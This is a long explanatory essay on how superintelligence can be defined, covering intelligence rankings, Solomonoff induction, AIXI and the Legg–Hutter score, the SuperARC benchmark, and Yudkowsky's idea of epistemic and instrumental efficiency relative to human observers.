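In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single scale that comparisons with animals suggest, with ants near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence at the top. They also reject the idea that AI will progress along it from narrow to general to superintelligent. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and they argue that nobody can list and weight them all without making arbitrary choices. Any formula that produces a single score will have rivals that are about as plausible and give very different results.

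In 1984, for example, the British decathlete Daley Thompson won the Olympic title with a score one point short of Jürgen Hingsen's world record. New scoring tables took effect the next year. Under them, Thompson's performances were worth 8,847 points and Hingsen's 8,832, so Thompson became the record holder without competing again.

Human performance doesn't provide a neutral set of weights either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that most of our plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. A list of tasks that people consider important will favour what people are good at. An IQ test can't replace the whole list. Even if IQ scores correlate with wider abilities in people, they may not in machines, and language models that score above the human average still fail at other things.

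Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, changes to a photograph too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs don't understand anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without casting doubt on human intelligence. They conclude that a single absurd failure or brilliant result is weak evidence of a system's general ability.

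They also expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. They don't give enough support for this prediction. A calculator's architecture also differs from the brain's, yet people have no advantage over it at any kind of arithmetic. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a blog post about Bostrom's ideas, offers a more specific reason. People can communicate only a small part of what they think, and the post suggests that our emotional intelligence may result from this limit. A machine might then need the same limit to have the same ability, which could make it impossible for a machine to beat people at everything.

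Even without a single scale, some comparisons are easy. If a machine is at least as good as a person at every task and better at some, it gets a higher total score however the tasks are weighted, as long as every weight is positive. Häggström similarly says that greater intelligence means improvement on one or more dimensions with no loss on the others. Bostrom's definition is close to this rule, but it also requires a large margin and allows a few exceptions. Because of those exceptions, the comparison depends on the weights again, since a critic could insist that the one thing people still do better is the most important.

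Bostrom doesn't seem to have needed the claim that minds fall on one scale. In the 2009 essay he described intelligence as a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. When the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributed to him the view that intelligence is a one-dimensional and potentially infinite quantity, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that this went beyond what Bostrom had claimed. Fodor's point about the growth equation still stands, but it concerns the speed of an intelligence explosion rather than the definition of superintelligence.

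Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to abandon the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Their argument supports using the terms more carefully, but it doesn't show that the categories are incoherent. A concept is incoherent if nothing could possibly satisfy it. Comparative superintelligence is only vague, with some clear cases and some unclear ones, and the concept "rich" is vague in the same way. "Rich" has no exact threshold, and accountants could disagree about how to value a pension or a painting, but a billionaire with no debts is rich by any method.

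The lack of a single scale causes more trouble for limit definitions. Yudkowsky's phrase "as good as possible" in every cognitive domain assumes that one mind could be the best at everything at once. But a mind with finite memory and time may have to give up some skill in one subject to gain more in another. There could then be many minds that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and no neutral way to say which is the most intelligent. Ranking them would require choosing weights, as Legg and Hutter did for their score.

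## Universal AI, a definition of intelligence built on prediction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published a theory of prediction that describes an ideal forecaster, which considers every pattern a computer could generate. Marcus Hutter later added planning, which turned the forecaster into an ideal agent called AIXI. He and Shane Legg then defined a score for intelligence that AIXI maximises, using weights taken from Solomonoff's theory. This work, known as universal AI, gives the most precise definition of superintelligence as a limit, although the agent at that limit is still often wrong.

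### Solomonoff's predictor

An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. As Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Both rules fit the four numbers, so the numbers alone don't determine which answer is right. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, and this preference for simpler explanations is known as Occam's razor.

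Solomonoff made the preference exact. In his theory, a hypothesis is a program that gives a probability to every possible sequence of data. The forecaster uses all of these hypotheses at once and gives more weight to those with shorter programs:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

Here x is the data so far, ν (nu) is one hypothesis, and ν(x) is the probability that this hypothesis gives to the data. K(ν) is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The forecaster adds up (Σ) the weighted probabilities from every computable hypothesis to get the combined probability, ξ (xi). Each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight, so a 30-bit hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 20-bit one.

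The forecaster divides ξ(x followed by 1) by ξ(x) to get the probability that the next bit is 1. This is the same as multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data, rescaling the weights so they add up to 1, and averaging the hypotheses' forecasts with those weights.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the formula as a combination of Occam's razor and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. Every computable hypothesis starts with a weight above zero, which matters because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose an ornithologist spreads her belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, from none to all. Each exact proportion then has a probability of zero, so after seeing a million black ravens and no others, she would still be certain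 that not all ravens are black. Solomonoff's forecaster avoids this problem because it gives the simple hypothesis that all ravens are black a weight of its own.

### Three hypotheses and four bits

A forecaster with only three hypotheses is enough to show how the weights change. The program lengths here are invented:

- Ones: every bit is 1. The program is 2 bits long, so the weight is 1/4.
- Coin: every bit is a fair coin flip. The program is 3 bits long, so the weight is 1/8.
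- Cycle: the pattern 1110 repeats forever. The program is 5 bits long, so the weight is 1/32.

The forecaster then observes 1, 1, 1 and 0. After rescaling, the weights and forecasts are:

| Data so far | Ones | Coin | Cycle | Forecast that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 11 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| 111 | 84.2% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 86.8% |
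| 1110 | 0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Coin gives each observed bit a probability of 50%, so each bit halves its weight before rescaling. Ones and Cycle both predict the first three bits with certainty, so they keep their original weights, and Ones stays ahead because its program is shorter. The fourth bit, a 0, rules out Ones. Cycle still has its original weight of 1/32, while Coin has fallen from 1/8 to 1/128, so Cycle is four times as probable as Coin despite its longer program.

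The forecaster made the best use of its three hypotheses and still gave the 0 only a 13% chance.

### The bound on total error

The extra loss from such mistakes is limited. If the true hypothesis, μ (mu), is computable, the mixture includes it, and so gives the data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives. The forecaster's total log loss can therefore exceed that of someone who knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence continues.

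In the example, Cycle starts with 1/13 of the total weight, so if Cycle is true, the forecaster's total loss cannot exceed log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Its loss on the first four bits is already 3.38, mostly from the unexpected 0, so all the later bits together can add at most 0.32.

Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for squared errors. In the notation used here, it is:

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

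The formula squares the difference between the forecaster's probability for each possible next symbol a and the true probability, then adds these squares over all symbols and all time steps t. E means the average over the sequences that μ could produce, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the total can't exceed about 69. A forecast for a single bit that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the total (0.1² for each of the two possible values). Errors that large can therefore occur on at most about 3,500 steps on average, even in an infinite sequence.

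Suppose the sequence has no randomness and the forecaster always guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. Each wrong guess means it gave the correct bit a probability of 50% or less, which adds at least 1 bit of log loss. The total loss is at most K bits, so the forecaster makes at most K wrong guesses. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee is weak when the shortest program is longer than the sequence anyone will ever see, because the bound then doesn't rule out a mistake on every bit.

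The bound applies to probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee correct guesses when the sequence is random. Legg and Hutter note that although a typical sequence of coin flips isn't computable, its probability distribution is. Because a fair coin's distribution is very simple, Solomonoff's forecaster soon gives each side a probability close to 50%. It then guesses correctly about half the time, and its log loss stays at about 1 bit per flip. No forecaster with the same information could do better on average, so its predictions are optimal in the long run but far from perfect.

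The binary digits of π look much like flips of a fair coin, but the flips have no pattern to find, whereas a short program can calculate the digits. The forecaster therefore makes only a limited number of mistakes on π and then predicts every digit correctly.

### AIXI adds planning

A forecaster only observes, whereas an agent's actions affect what happens next. AIXI therefore uses hypotheses about how the world responds to actions. In each round, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. It then chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history, using this formula:

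π* = argmax over π of Σ w(ν | h) × V(ν, π, h)

Here, h is the history of actions, observations and rewards so far. The term w(ν | h) is the current weight of hypothesis ν, calculated as in Solomonoff's method. V(ν, π, h) is the total future reward the agent would expect if ν were true and it followed policy π, with distant rewards usually counting for less. "Argmax" means the policy that makes the sum largest.

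Planning matters whenever the best result requires a short-term sacrifice. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns a larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward will never climb, but AIXI will climb once it has learned how the slide works.

AIXI also explores without a separate instruction to do so. Genewein and colleagues explain that it tries something new when it expects the information to lead to more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough.

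Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows that the best choice can have a terrible result. A man puts twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. If you say "yes", he gives you the note, and if you say "no", he keeps it. After twelve rounds, "yes" is the sensible answer. But in the thirteenth round, he will shoot anyone who says "yes". Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive, while AIXI would probably say "yes". AIXI is optimal only on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

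### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score expresses this as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Υ (upsilon) is the score of an agent that follows policy π. The sum covers every computable environment μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1, and V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward there. Each environment determines what earns a reward, so it includes a goal. K(μ) is the length of the environment's shortest description, so performance in simple environments counts for more.

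The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. It can only play chess, which has little weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it could learn something in almost any environment.

AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted sum. The score therefore makes prediction central to intelligence. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala interprets the score as a measure of the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will bring the most reward.

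Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the end of a continuum that runs through AGI and ASI. They define ASI as remaining below AIXI in general ability and in how much it can learn from a given amount of data. They add that AIXI starts without any training, so it should be compared with a learning algorithm rather than a trained language model. A specialised algorithm might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually wins if both get the same training data and the set of tests keeps getting broader.

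### Why nobody can build the limit

To use Solomonoff's formula exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs produce the data seen so far. Some programs run for a long time without output, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether such a program will eventually produce the right bits or run forever without output.

A computer can still approach the answer by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to the total whenever that program's output matches the data. The total rises towards ξ(x), but the computer can't determine how close it is. The forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so it can move up or down for as long as the calculation continues.

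No program can match Solomonoff's guarantee of making only a limited number of mistakes on each computable sequence, because every program that predicts sequences gets some computable sequence wrong at every step. AIXI can't be a program either, so it can't include itself in its model of the world. Researchers have since extended the theory to deal with this second limitation.

In principle, programs can get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter imagine a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during, for example, its first thousand steps. If later rewards count for very little, a program that follows the table scores almost as well as AIXI. Such a program exists, but knowing that doesn't tell an engineer what the table's entries should be.

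### Pretraining as an approximation

A more practical approach is to train a neural network on many kinds of sequence. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* why this could lead to something like Solomonoff's forecaster. Suppose a trainer repeatedly picks a data source at random, using fixed weights, and trains a network to predict that source's output with the lowest possible log loss, without telling it which source was picked. The network's average loss is the entropy of the whole mixture plus a penalty for any difference between its forecasts and the mixture's. An ideal network would reduce the penalty to zero by forecasting exactly as the weighted mixture does. If the sources are all computable and the weights are Solomonoff's, the network becomes Solomonoff's forecaster.

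Real training can only approximate universal prediction. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of programs with limited length and running time, and proposed relaxing these limits as the networks grew. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a language model on internet text can be seen as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and that the approximation improves with scale. In their view, the next step in following AIXI would be to add explicit planning to the predictor. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and that current models have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

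Li and Teng found a reason to be cautious about the word "approximation". If a network's total log loss, averaged over the mixture, is η (eta) bits above the minimum, its total squared error on a source with weight w could still grow by an amount proportional to η/w. If η is 0.01 bits and w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the guaranteed limit on the error rises from about 14 to about 11,500.

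The proof that errors of this size can occur starts with the ideal forecaster and changes it so that, after one very unlikely opening, it assigns 50% to each of a long run of bits it could have predicted. Because the opening is so rare, the change hardly affects the average loss, and the extra error averaged over all sources is only proportional to η. But on a source that always begins this way, the forecaster makes every one of those errors. This could help explain why AI models do well on benchmarks overall but fail badly on rare kinds of task.

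A model may also achieve low log loss without using Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any good general predictor will exploit statistical regularities, so good compression is weak evidence that a model weights programs by their length. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π exactly, but a model that has learned only how often each digit follows another can't compress them. This criticism of the evidence is fair, but it doesn't show that language models use only such simple statistics, and the paper allows that a neural network may carry out algorithms internally.

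### The SuperARC test

SuperARC is an attempt to test for this ability directly. Hector Zenil's team at King's College London designed it to measure progress towards superintelligence without relying on human performance. The college announced in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) that the results showed leading language models were still far from AGI or superintelligence. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues give the full account in *SuperARC* (Nature Communications, 2026).

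In the main test, a model sees 100 short binary sequences and has to give a formula or program that reproduces each one. The score is:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a real rule, ρ₂ is the share for which it only listed the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ is the share it copied. Wrong answers add nothing to the score. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the corresponding answers compressed the sequences.

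ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models, at 0.042 out of 1. It reproduced every sequence, but only by listing positions. Fifteen other models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored zero because all their answers were wrong. The paper's own method, which combines the results of running a huge number of tiny programs, scored perfectly.

These results are much weaker evidence than they appear. The authors measured complexity with their own method, which they acknowledge excels "by design". The zeros also don't show that the newer models were worse at finding rules. Copying a sequence counts as a correct answer, and several older models earned a little credit by copying all 100, so a newer model that tried to find a rule and failed would score less than one that didn't try. For a short, irregular sequence, copying may even be the best answer, because no shorter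 description exists.

Language models did better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues excluded those sequences from the main score because they thought the models had memorised well-known examples. This precaution is reasonable but leaves a very narrow test. AI systems have since produced results that require much more abstraction than these puzzles. Genewein and colleagues mention one from 2026, a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

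Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also write that algorithmic information theory can accurately predict a sequence "regardless of the string's complexity". That can't be true of fair coin flips. Even Solomonoff's forecaster predicts the next flip correctly only half the time, because a program that reproduces the earlier flips gives no information about the next one.

### Dependence on the choice of universal machine

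The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, this is the language of a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, so choosing a different machine changes the weights.

For prediction, the choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate. One universal machine can run another's programs with the help of an interpreter. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, switching machines lengthens the shortest version of any program by at most 500 bits, so the limit on mistakes rises by at most 500. Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

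With little data, however, the forecast can depend heavily on the choice of machine. If the program lengths of Ones and Cycle were swapped on another machine, the forecaster in the earlier example would give the fourth bit an 87% chance of being 0 instead of 13%, and neither machine is the correct one.

More seriously, a bad choice of machine can prevent AIXI from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a machine that gives a very high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never rewards it again if it deviates. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it can't distinguish this world from the normal one, so its belief in the punishment never weakens. With one version of this machine, AIXI is 99% sure of the punishment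 and will keep following the policy as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

AIXI can get stuck like this because it learns the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. A forecaster that only observes doesn't have this problem, since it sees what happens regardless of what it predicted.

The Legg–Hutter score has the same weakness because it uses the same weights. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum under weights set by another. They also show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", though AIXI may still serve as a gold standard relative to a chosen machine.

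One reply is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Rathmanner and Hutter consider calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine everyone accepts, but they admit that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Requiring a short interpreter may not exclude many machines either. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine in the example needs at most seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. An interpreter that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs can also be fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

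Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss a modified agent, BayesExp, whose performance approaches the best possible on average over time, whichever machine its designer picks. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That would probably make a bad starting point matter less, but it wouldn't identify a correct set of weights. Universal AI therefore describes a different "most intelligent agent" for each universal machine.

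### The dispute over Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for simplicity itself. They say that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They point out that simple and complex things exist together throughout nature, such as particles and the galaxies they form, or organic molecules and the mammals they form. And they ask why scientists should choose one hypothesis when they could report the predictions of every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence.

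The charge of vagueness doesn't apply to Solomonoff's theory once somebody has chosen a universal machine, because program length is then exact. The examples from nature aren't decisive either, because the theory measures the length of the rule that produces something rather than the size of the result. A galaxy contains an enormous number of particles, but the laws that produced it may be short.

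Solomonoff's forecaster combines all the hypotheses into a single probability rather than choosing one hypothesis, but Dominitz and Manski would probably still consider that probability too confident. In the earlier example, after three 1s, they could report that the chance of another 1 is 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on the hypothesis. That reflects more accurately what the data establish, but it is little help to someone who has to bet on the next bit.

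Some preference for shorter programs is also hard to avoid. There are infinitely many hypotheses, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Only finitely many have programs shorter than any given length, so weights that add up to 1 must be very small for nearly all of the long ones. This argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why each extra bit should halve the weight, or why a particular 20-bit hypothesis should be more probable than a particular 30-bit one.

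The best defence of Occam's razor doesn't require the truth to be simple. Dominitz and Manski themselves quote the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who justifies the razor in machine learning as a means to an end, without assuming that the best hypothesis is simple. Solomonoff's error bound supports a similar defence. The bound holds in every computable world, and only allows more mistakes in a more complicated one before the forecaster has learned its pattern. This defence does require the forecaster to see what happened, which it won't if the relevant data are missing.

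This answers the objection for Solomonoff's forecaster, because more data can correct its weights. The defence is much less convincing for the Legg–Hutter score, which Dominitz and Manski were criticising, because the score's weights are fixed. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, but someone who wants a machine to practise medicine has no reason to care less about a disease because it takes longer to describe.

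## Definitions that require only better predictions than ours

Universal AI defines superintelligence by an ideal agent that nobody can build. A less demanding approach is also based on prediction but compares a machine's predictions with ours. The machine may often be wrong, as long as people can't tell in advance how it will be wrong.

Yudkowsky calls this property efficiency in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped found. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't predict any directional bias in its estimates. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Yudkowsky considers an agent with both properties, relative to all of humanity and in every domain, almost surely superintelligent. Like Good and Bostrom,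 he compares the machine with people, but he looks at whether people could correct its estimates or strategies rather than at how far ahead it is.

### Errors that nobody can predict

A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But Yudkowsky argues that nobody could sensibly use the lightness of hydrogen atoms to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, since the estimate would already account for their weight. He thinks knowing better than a superintelligence is at least as implausible as predicting, without private information, that Microsoft's share price will rise 20% in six months. The price may well rise that much, but if people could reliably predict the rise, they would already have bought the shares.

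Suppose a machine estimates that each of many sealed jars contains 1,000 beans. Half the jars contain 1,100 and half contain 900, and they all look the same. For each jar, the machine will buy or sell a ticket for $1,000 that pays $1 per bean in the jar. An observer who thinks the estimates are too low and buys a ticket for every jar gains $100 on half of them and loses $100 on the other half. Selling tickets does no better. The observer gains nothing on average, even though the machine's estimate is off by 100 beans for every jar.

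The table compares this machine with one that has a bias, before and after it corrects its estimate:

| Machine's estimate | Jars with 1,100 beans | Jars with 900 beans | Buyer's average gain per jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 40% | $20 |
| 1,020 | 60% | 40% | $0 |

After the correction, the estimate is still too low for 60% of the jars, so the observer can usually predict the direction of the error. Betting on that direction earns no profit, because larger losses on the other 40% cancel the gains. Efficiency therefore has to refer to the average error, or require the machine to state a probability for each outcome and accept bets at those odds. Similarly, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement on prediction notes that the stock market rises on most days, which is compatible with efficiency if occasional large falls balance the frequent small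 rises.

None of this requires a machine with unlimited powers. Yudkowsky compares such a machine to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect you.

### Strategies that nobody can improve

If you can think of a plan that would produce two million paperclips, you have reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips would follow a plan that produces only one million. It might know a plan even better than yours, but it probably wouldn't use the worse one. Yudkowsky writes the comparison as E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁], where π₀ is the policy that produces one million paperclips, π₁ is yours, U measures how well the machine achieves its goal, and E[U | π] is the value of U you expect if it follows policy π. If the machine follows π₀ anyway, you have probably misjudged one of the two policies.

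*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies this to chess. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, is instrumentally efficient relative to most players. If he makes a move that looks bad to them, they should look for what they missed. He isn't efficient relative to the chess program Stockfish, which can find better moves than his.

An agent that usually beats you may still not be efficient, because an opponent who is only moderately better than you will make some blunders that you correctly recognise. The definition of efficiency requires no margin, since an agent that always tied with your best idea would qualify, but in practice an agent needs a large lead to avoid every mistake that someone else could catch. Tally 2, the hypothetical machine that is slightly better than the best living person at almost everything, would probably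 not qualify.

Companies are not efficient either, so Yudkowsky denies that they are superintelligences. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, even though many investors had known for years that it should. A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. A system that is smarter than people in only some ways could be very valuable or very dangerous. Yudkowsky largely agrees, and expects most alignment problems to appear before full superintelligence. Efficiency therefore works better as a definition of superintelligence than as a threshold for when to start worrying.

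Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares merge understanding with acting when they define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Google Maps, for example, predicts commute times but can't clear the traffic. If the two kinds of efficiency are kept separate, someone who accepts this objection can still use epistemic efficiency alone as a standard for understanding.

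### Learning which actions will work

Sotala's 2017 paper puts more emphasis on how an agent learns. It defines capability as the ability to learn, from small amounts of data, to predict which actions will best further one's goals. Predicting which actions are best can require much less than predicting what will happen.

One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than he expected, and strangely quiet for such a hot fire. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they left. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He chose the right action without predicting the collapse or knowing its cause.

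Sotala accepts that small measurement errors can grow until a long-range forecast is useless, and that no AI could make a single plan covering every possibility. But he thinks an AI could still be superhuman at adapting as events unfold, just as a chess expert can beat a novice without working out a win from the first move. In poker and warfare, too, good decisions improve the odds without guaranteeing the result.

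He also argues that human limits probably aren't the limits of intelligence. The birth canal restricts the size of our brains, and it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly that size. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed ours, but it doesn't show by how much. A machine might also predict well in fields where we can't. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters useful evidence.

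Unlike definitions based on performance, Sotala's account requires the ability to learn from little data. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players after training on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. It was superhuman at Go but not at learning Go from a few games.

### Predicting the result without the moves

If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to the claim that, where perfect play isn't possible, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. They may still be able to predict who will win.

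This seems paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can do no better than give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, there is probably a good reason for it that you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You know that whatever move Deep Blue makes will probably be good, but your probabilities for the individual moves don't include this. Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules wouldn't need this extra knowledge.

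Vinge's principle holds only for observers with limited time. As one reader objected, anyone could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper, but that would take far too long.

A much stronger player stands out because the result is predictable even though the moves are not. Unpredictable moves alone are not a sign of intelligence, because the moves of evenly matched players can also be hard to predict. *predicting chess and horses* (2019) covers 6,082 positions from games between such players, where each position had at least ten moves almost as good as the best. The players chose the top-ranked move only 17.76% of the time, and a model that always bet on the favourite was right less than 18% of the time.

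In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to AIs that act in the real world. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals. Their argument depends on three conditions that a game against Stockfish meets.

The lead has to be large. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, so even someone who knew which was stronger could not have been confident about any one game. The goal also has to be achievable. Carlsen could probably beat an ordinary player after giving up a rook, but nobody can win with only a king, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. And the observer has to know the goal. We know that Stockfish is trying to win, but two equally capable superintelligences could want completely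 different things. People might still recognise some of the steps towards an unknown goal. If they found superconducting cables in an alien machine, they could guess that the cables carried power without knowing what it was for.

### Which observers, in which domains

Someone who lifts the jars of beans can feel which ones are heavier, and so can make $100 on every ticket. The machine that estimates 1,000 for each jar is efficient relative to people who only look at the jars, but not relative to people who lift them.

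Private information is a problem for the idea of efficiency relative to all of humanity. If a superintelligence that has never seen inside your pocket guesses that it holds five coins, and you know it holds seven, you can correct it. Taken literally, the definition would therefore require a machine to have everyone's private information before it could be efficient relative to everyone in every domain. Yudkowsky rules out private information in the Microsoft example, and the general definition needs a similar restriction to people who have the same evidence as the machine.

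Efficiency can also be too easy to achieve. A sheet of paper with "50%" written on it is an efficient forecaster of fair coin flips relative to everyone, because nobody can do better. Efficiency is impressive only in domains where people can predict something, so anyone who claims efficiency has to name the domain.

Even then, people would find it hard to confirm that a machine's estimates are unbiased. Unbiased estimates would be too high half the time. If the machine's are too high 60% of the time, a standard statistical test needs about 200 checked estimates for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. At 52%, it needs about 4,900. Nobody can exactly check even one estimate of how much hydrogen the Sun contains. And if one group finds no bias, another still might.

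Strategies are even harder to judge. When a machine's plan looks bad, either the machine or the person judging it has made a mistake. In chess, the result of the game usually helps to show which. A plan for an economy might take decades, and nobody would learn what the alternative would have achieved. An ordinary system should not get the benefit of the doubt that a superintelligence might deserve. One reader of the Arbital entry guessed that when Google Maps gives directions that look stupid, they are actually stupid about 40% of the time.

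Another reader offered a proof that any superintelligence must be efficient. A superintelligence is better than people at every task, including predicting its own errors, so if people could predict one of its biases, it could too, and it would then correct the bias. But being better at a task overall doesn't mean succeeding every time a person would. A machine could find a thousand times as many of its own errors as people do and still miss one that they find.

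### The comparison with markets

Yudkowsky took the idea of efficiency from economics. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, the prices of widely traded shares already reflect the available information, so people can't reliably profit by predicting them. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred the name "inexploitable prices", because the hypothesis doesn't imply that markets are wise or fair. They imagine that nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario and that Nintendo shares cost a dollar. The first fund to find out would buy the shares and push up the price until the knowledge was worthless.

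There are exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friends of theirs made good money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect the market, and that Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from an investment in Bank of America. These individual successes prove little, since some of the millions of investors are bound to be lucky.

A rule that keeps working is stronger evidence. In 1993 the economists Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported one for US shares between 1965 and 1989. Buying shares that had done well over the previous six months, and selling those that had done badly, earned about 12% a year. But in the spring of 2009 the shares that had done badly recovered so sharply that the strategy lost heavily. Economists still disagree about whether its profits come from pricing mistakes or are a reward for taking this kind of risk. Efficiency is hard to establish even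 for markets, which produce new prices every day, and it will be much harder to establish for a machine that makes long-term forecasts.

Markets also differ from a machine in how errors get corrected. Traders correct a price because they can profit from it. When nobody can profit, as with the bad chief executive, the mistake can last for years. A machine would have to find its own errors, so markets show that efficient predictions are possible, but not that intelligence alone would produce them. Markets aren't an example of instrumental efficiency either, since, as Yudkowsky notes, nobody knows how to pay a stock market to design a nuclear power plant.

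*Logical Induction* (2016) formalizes the market comparison by describing a market in mathematical statements, where a price of 0.75 means a 75% probability that the statement is true. Traders bet against these prices while a separate process gradually proves more statements. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient program can exploit it. A program is efficient, roughly, if the time it needs to choose the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

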